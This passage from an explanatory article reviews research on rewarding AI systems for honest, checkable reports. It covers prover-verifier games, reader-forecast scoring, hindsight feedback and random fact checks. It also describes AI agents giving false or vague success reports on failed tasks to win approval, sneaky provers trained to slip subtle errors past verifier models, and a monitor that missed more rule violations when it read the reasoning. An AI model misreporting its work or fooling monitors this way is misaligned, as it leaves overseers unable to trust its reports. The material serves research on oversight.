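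In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, reading the reasoning made a monitor worse. The monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, examined records of simulated work in which GPT-6 Astra had broken security rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full reasoning. An ideal monitor could never lose accuracy by reading more, so the loss must come from how this one used the text. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning. The system card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse.

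## What can be rewarded instead of approval?

Anwar and colleagues' reward for informative reasoning leaves the overseer's opinion out of the score. Other designs still use a reader's reaction but combine it with a fact that the report can't change. The table compares four of these designs.

| Design | What earns the reward | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A correct answer that a small model recognizes as correct | Problems with known answers |
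| Reader forecasts | A text that helps a reader make accurate predictions | Questions with known answers, and a model that imitates a reader |
| Hindsight feedback | Advice that people still like after seeing its results | Real or simulated outcomes |
| Random checks | A report that pleases the overseer, or proves accurate if someone checks it | Ground truth for a random share of reports |

### Correct answers that a weaker model can check

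Rewarding correctness alone can make answers harder to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions became largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors as on less optimized solutions.

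Approval played no part in this training, which is why Wen and colleagues needed their comparison with models trained on correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues wanted solutions that were both correct and *legible*, meaning that a reader could check them and would notice any error. They adapted the *prover-verifier game*, which Anil and colleagues had introduced in 2021. Their version has three roles:

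- The *verifier* is a small language model that reads a problem and a solution and scores how likely the solution is to be correct.
- The *helpful prover* tries to write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly.
- The *sneaky prover* tries to write wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

One large model plays both provers, and the prompt sets its role. In the main experiment, the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth as much computation as the prover.

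In each round, the researchers first train a new verifier on solutions they already know to be correct or incorrect. They then freeze the verifier and train the provers against it. The next verifier also trains on these provers' solutions, so it can learn to reject tricks that fooled the previous one.

The provers' reward depends on both the verifier's score and the true answer. Let $V'$ be the amount by which a solution's score exceeds the average for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The reward is

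$$R=\begin{cases}V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer suits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V'>0 \text{ and the answer does not suit the role,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V'\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The helpful prover is supposed to give correct answers, and the sneaky prover wrong ones. If the helpful prover writes a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average, its reward is −0.8, whereas a reward for persuasion alone would be +0.8. A correct solution that scores below average gets −1, so the helpful prover has to be convincing as well as correct.

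The game is designed to have two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover always finds the correct answer and the verifier always accepts it. *Soundness* means that no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Kirchner and colleagues prove that both properties hold exactly when the game has an equilibrium in which the verifier commits to a strategy and the provers choose their best responses. The proof assumes that provers can use any strategy. Real language models can't, so the proof doesn't guarantee that training will succeed.

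### What the 2024 game achieved

As the rounds progressed, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the starting model, which solved far fewer problems. This is fairly good evidence, because 75 people made 15,983 judgments. But the researchers excluded problems for which they had only correct or only incorrect solutions, so we can learn little from the result about very easy or very hard problems.

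The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the loss at about 20 percentage points, with accuracy of 60 percent instead of 80.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In the first round, one of its solutions added 45 and 90 and got 110. A later solution calculated how much paint would cover 1,150 square feet of wall at 400 square feet per gallon. It divided the right numbers but got 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so rounded up to four gallons when three would have been enough. People also caught fewer of the errors in later rounds, but this finding is weaker because it comes from a pilot study. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected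 their judgments.

The verifier's size also affected how robust it became, and a developer can't simply use the largest available judge. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack the verifiers. After the first round, none fooled a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 training steps. They could still fool one a thousandth of the prover's size for several more rounds. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar model.

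The researchers also tried a reward that always ranked an answer's correctness above its persuasiveness, but the game worked less well. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers settled into different styles, which let the verifier identify the author without checking the mathematics. A test with a small classifier supports this explanation. The classifier could easily tell the two provers' solutions apart throughout training with this reward, but could barely do so by the last round with the original one.

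In another variant, the prover earned only the verifier's score, whether or not the solution was correct. The researchers stopped each round when accuracy fell below 20 percent, then trained a new verifier on correctly labeled solutions from that round. This resembles the repeated refitting that Gao and colleagues analyzed. Accuracy generally took longer to collapse in later rounds, so the correct new labels helped. In the flawed pilot study, however, people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

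These results are hard to extend to work reports. A mathematics problem has one known answer, and the reward depends only on matching it. A solution that reached the right answer through a false step could still earn full reward if the verifier missed the step. A coding agent's report may contain a dozen claims, and someone would have to check each one to apply the same method fully.

The reader may also make mistakes that the verifier doesn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that most work on verifying model outputs either uses verification for training or assumes that the checker is always right. People who rely on reports can be wrong, so developers would still need to test with people whether answers that satisfy a small verifier are easier to judge.

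### Separating the solving from the explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that using one model to find the answer and another to explain it might have avoided some of the legibility tax. Kim and Lee tried this in 2026. They first trained a *solver* for correctness alone, then trained a *translator* to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer.

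The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it writes a convincing argument for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give it the correct answer in this role, so it knows which answer to avoid without solving the problem. In the faithful role, it loses reward if it changes the solver's answer. If the solver was wrong, it also loses reward for a write-up that is more convincing than average.

They used Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translator and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 grade-school problems.

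| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done so badly partly because its prover had to write the final proof without reasoning first. The 35-point gap is therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy must be lost to gain legibility.

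Kim and Lee did not test whether people could check the translations more easily. They observed that the texts became shorter and more structured, but the false reports that misled Wen and colleagues' evaluators were also well organized. The solver was wrong on 43 percent of the problems, and a faithful translator writes up those wrong answers clearly too. A human study would have to show that readers can still reject them.

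For coding agents, this design would let one model do the repair and another write the report. The repairing model's reasoning would then face no pressure to please a reader. But if that model wrongly concluded that the server was fixed, and the second model faithfully reported that conclusion, the report would be false.

### Scoring the reader's forecasts

A legible answer can still leave a reader too confident. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model based on how accurately readers made predictions after reading its text.

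The researchers start with a question whose answer they know. They turn it into a broader request, such as one for a paragraph about a topic, and the model writes the paragraph. A reader then sees the paragraph and the original question and assigns probabilities to possible answers. The model's reward depends on the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

The reward must be a *proper scoring rule*, one that makes honest forecasts score best, like the squared-error rule described earlier. If $p$ is the true distribution over answers $y$, a rule $R$ is proper when, for every alternative forecast $\hat p$,

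$$\sum_y p(y)\,R(p,y)\;\ge\;\sum_y p(y)\,R(\hat p,y).$$

A reward for forecasts is *strictly proper* if only the true distribution maximizes its expected value. Band and colleagues used one such reward, the log score $R(\hat p,y)=\log \hat p(y)$.

Suppose a coding agent's evidence implies a 30 percent chance that the server will start after its repair. A report that leads the reader to forecast 30 percent has an expected score of

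$$0.3\log 0.3+0.7\log 0.7\approx-0.61.$$

A vague report that leaves the reader forecasting 50 percent scores −0.69. A confident report that leads the reader to forecast 90 percent averages −1.64, because the score is very low whenever the server fails. An overseer who judged only the wording might have preferred the confident report.

This reward depends on everything in the text that affects the forecast. An agent that misled the reader with true but selective statements would score lower, just as it would for a false claim. An accurate report written so badly that the reader misunderstood it would also score poorly.

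Band and colleagues first taught Llama 2 7B to express uncertainty. They collected several of its answers to each request, had another model summarize them, and trained Llama to imitate the summaries. If 90 percent of the answers made the same claim, for example, the summary would give that claim 90 percent confidence. They then trained Llama on the forecast reward, using a model in place of the reader to avoid the cost of human forecasts.

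Human readers made the forecasts in the final test and were told to ignore what they already knew. The researchers measured *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident readers were and how often they were right.

| Training | Readers' accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for giving the correct answer | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Imitation of summaries that express confidence | 57.4% | 0.163 |
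| Imitation, then reward for readers' forecasts | 60.1% | 0.116 |

When the model was rewarded for correct answers, readers' accuracy and calibration error added up to 100 percent. This suggests that readers treated nearly every answer as certain, even though about 40 percent were wrong. Rewarding correct answers did not teach the model to tell readers which answers to doubt.

Most of the improvement came from imitation, before Band and colleagues introduced the forecast reward. The further drop from 0.163 to 0.116 is less certain, because the 95 percent confidence intervals overlap slightly. Tests with simulated readers showed a similar drop, from 0.166 to 0.108, with a much narrower margin of error. The forecast reward probably helped, but the total improvement in the table overstates its contribution.

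The model's expressions of confidence also worked on unfamiliar subjects, though less well. On biomedical questions, where only 39 percent of its answers were correct, its calibration error with simulated readers was 0.342, compared with 0.620 for the model rewarded for correct answers. The readers were still far too confident in its answers.

Band and colleagues included a KL penalty to discourage the policy from exploiting the model that stands in for the reader. Their test with people shows that the stand-in worked reasonably well, but many of the policy's statements gave percentages, which leave little room for misinterpretation. They suggest future work should examine whether people and models interpret vaguer phrases the same way.

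Another weakness is that the reward depends on which questions are chosen. If every question is about whether the server starts, the agent loses no reward for hiding that the repair deleted some data. Band and colleagues used trivia questions in place of the questions people face in real decisions, and acknowledge that a more representative set would be better. For work reports, a developer would have to choose questions that cover the important facts and keep them hidden from the agent until it has written the report.

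### Feedback after the consequences

The developer with the failed database fix could simply restart the server before judging the report. Liang and colleagues built the same kind of delay into training by having simulated shoppers rate their chatbot only after the purchase.

The difference between ordinary and delayed ratings comes down to whose beliefs determine the outcome being rated. Let $s$ be the state of the world, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and $z$ the shopper's state of mind after the conversation. Let $U(s,z)$ measure how well the shopper's resulting decision turns out. The two values are

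$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(z)}[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s,z)].$$

Here $b(z)$ is the shopper's belief about the world, which the chatbot can influence. $P$ is a simulator's prediction, made without access to the conversation. With hindsight feedback, the chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but it gains nothing by making the shopper expect a better result than the purchase will bring.

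For example, suppose a television has a one-in-three chance of having the resolution a shopper needs. Buying it scores 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. A chatbot that convinces the shopper that the television has the right resolution produces a foresight value of 1, but its average score with hindsight is −1/3. If the chatbot instead admits it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing and the score is 0, so the admission earns more reward with hindsight.

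Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 real people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Each participant asked about the products, decided whether to buy one, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement and chose whether to return it. Afterward, all participants rated the service again.

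| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have found almost no difference between the chatbots, because buyers discovered the difference later, when they learned what they had bought. Immediate satisfaction correlated with purchase scores for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but the researchers found no significant correlation for the other one.

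The differences are large, but the study used only ten shopping scenarios. Participants received prewritten replies, so ten people with the same chatbot and scenario judged the same text. The study is therefore good evidence of how people reacted to these replies, but weaker evidence of how often each chatbot would write such replies in new situations.

The benefit may extend beyond shopping. Training on hindsight ratings from the shopping task raised the average score on a hallucination test from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings left it at 0.43. Hindsight ratings also produced higher purchase scores, or their equivalents, for chatbots trained to recommend restaurants and university courses.

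Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator can be useful, because the chatbot's messages can't influence the simulator's errors. This removes the incentive to manipulate the simulator, but the errors can still distort the reward. If a simulator always predicted that database repairs would work, training would again favor claims of success. Predicting the effects of a complicated repair is much harder than predicting whether a television has a listed feature, and the researchers acknowledge that one simple simulation may not capture long chains of events.

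People also see only the consequences of what they chose to do. In the study, participants who bought nothing received no further information, so someone a chatbot talked out of a good purchase might never have found out. Williams and colleagues' booking assistant learned to discourage trips when its booking tool failed. Hindsight feedback might not have stopped that unless the user also learned what would have happened otherwise.

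### Random fact checks

A developer can also keep approval as the usual reward but score a random share of reports with a fact check instead. The three-report example shows how much checking this would take. Suppose the task failed, and a check gives the honest report 1, the vague report 0.3 and the false report 0. Without a check, they earn the same approval as before: 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9.

If the developer checks each report with probability $q$, the expected scores are

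$$\begin{aligned}
\text{honest:}\quad & 0.2(1-q)+q=0.2+0.8q,\\
\text{vague:}\quad & 0.6(1-q)+0.3q=0.6-0.3q,\\
\text{false:}\quad & 0.9(1-q)=0.9-0.9q.
\end{aligned}$$

The honest report has a higher expected score than the vague one when $q$ exceeds about 0.36, and a higher expected score than the false one when $q$ exceeds about 0.41.

The training objective uses the expected reward, so these scores can go directly into the formula for the best policy. The table uses the same starting probabilities as before and $\beta=0.1$.

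| Share of reports checked | Honest | Vague | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When about 27 percent of reports are checked, the honest report becomes the most common even though another report still scores higher, because the starting model was already more likely to write the honest one. With weaker pressure from approval, a lower rate would be enough. But as the example shows, checking one report in ten can leave most reports on failed tasks false.

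A developer could raise the penalty for lying instead of checking more reports. If a false claim scored −5 when a check exposed it, the honest report would outscore it at any checking rate above about 10 percent. But the vague report would still outscore the honest one until the rate reached 36 percent. At a checking rate of 20 percent, training would almost eliminate the false claim but leave 68 percent of reports vague. The developer would also have to lower the score for evasion.

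The agent must not be able to predict which reports the developer will check. Suppose half of the tasks have a test suite, and the developer checks all of those and no others. The developer checks 50 percent of tasks overall, but the agent can see which tasks have tests. Almost all its reports on failed tasks with tests would then be honest, while 79 percent of its reports on failed tasks without tests would be false.

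More checking is also needed if the checker makes mistakes. If the checker wrongly confirmed one in five false claims and gave each a score of 1, honesty would score highest only if the checking rate were above about 47 percent. If those mistakes followed a pattern, training would favor the false claims that the checker tended to miss.

### Scoring the report separately from the work

Random checks don't work if they punish the agent for admitting that it failed. A test suite measures whether the repair works, so a developer might give 0 to every report on a failed repair, including the honest one. The expected scores are then $0.2(1-q)$, $0.6(1-q)$ and $0.9(1-q)$. The false report still earns the most unless the developer checks every report.

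Checking half the reports in this way has the same effect on failed tasks as doubling $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2. The honest report then has a probability of 0.17, the vague one 0.44 and the false one 0.39. These checks still reward repairs that work, so they could encourage an agent to complete the tasks it can, but they don't encourage it to admit failure on the others.

Giving an honest admission full marks creates a different problem, the trade-off between effort and honesty that Prendergast described. Suppose a working repair, truthfully reported, earns 0.9 without a check and 1 with one. On average, it earns $0.7(1-q)$ more than an admitted failure, where $q$ is the checking rate. If the developer checks half the reports, the agent gains only 0.35 by finishing the job, and if the developer checks all of them, the agent gains nothing.

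The developer can avoid this by scoring the report and the work separately. In the example, an extra 0.7 for a repair that passes the check restores the lead to 0.7 at every checking rate. Scores for reports on failed tasks don't change, so honest reports still score highest on those tasks when the checking rate is above 0.41. But the developer needs a way to check both whether the repair works and whether the report describes it accurately.

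### How many checks it takes to detect drift

Random checks can also reveal whether overseers are becoming easier to mislead. Held-out judges cost less, but they may share the overseer's mistakes. To measure the false positive rate, a developer needs a sample of reports known to be false.

Suppose the rate rises from 5 to 10 percent during training. The standard approximation for the number of false reports needed in each of two samples, one from before and one from after, is

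$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The constants correspond to a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. With $p_1=0.05$ and $p_2=0.10$, the answer is about 430 false reports in each sample. To detect a smaller rise, from 5 to 7.5 percent, the developer would need nearly 1,500.

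Detecting a larger change takes fewer checks. For the 18-point rise in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the formula gives about 107 wrong programs per version, close to the roughly 100 they had.

If one report in five is false, a developer has to check about 2,150 reports to collect a sample of 430 false ones. The checks used for the reward can also supply these samples, as long as the overseer judges each report before seeing the result of the check. But if the developer checks only 5 percent of reports, collecting one sample would take about 43,000 reports, more than the 31,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning.
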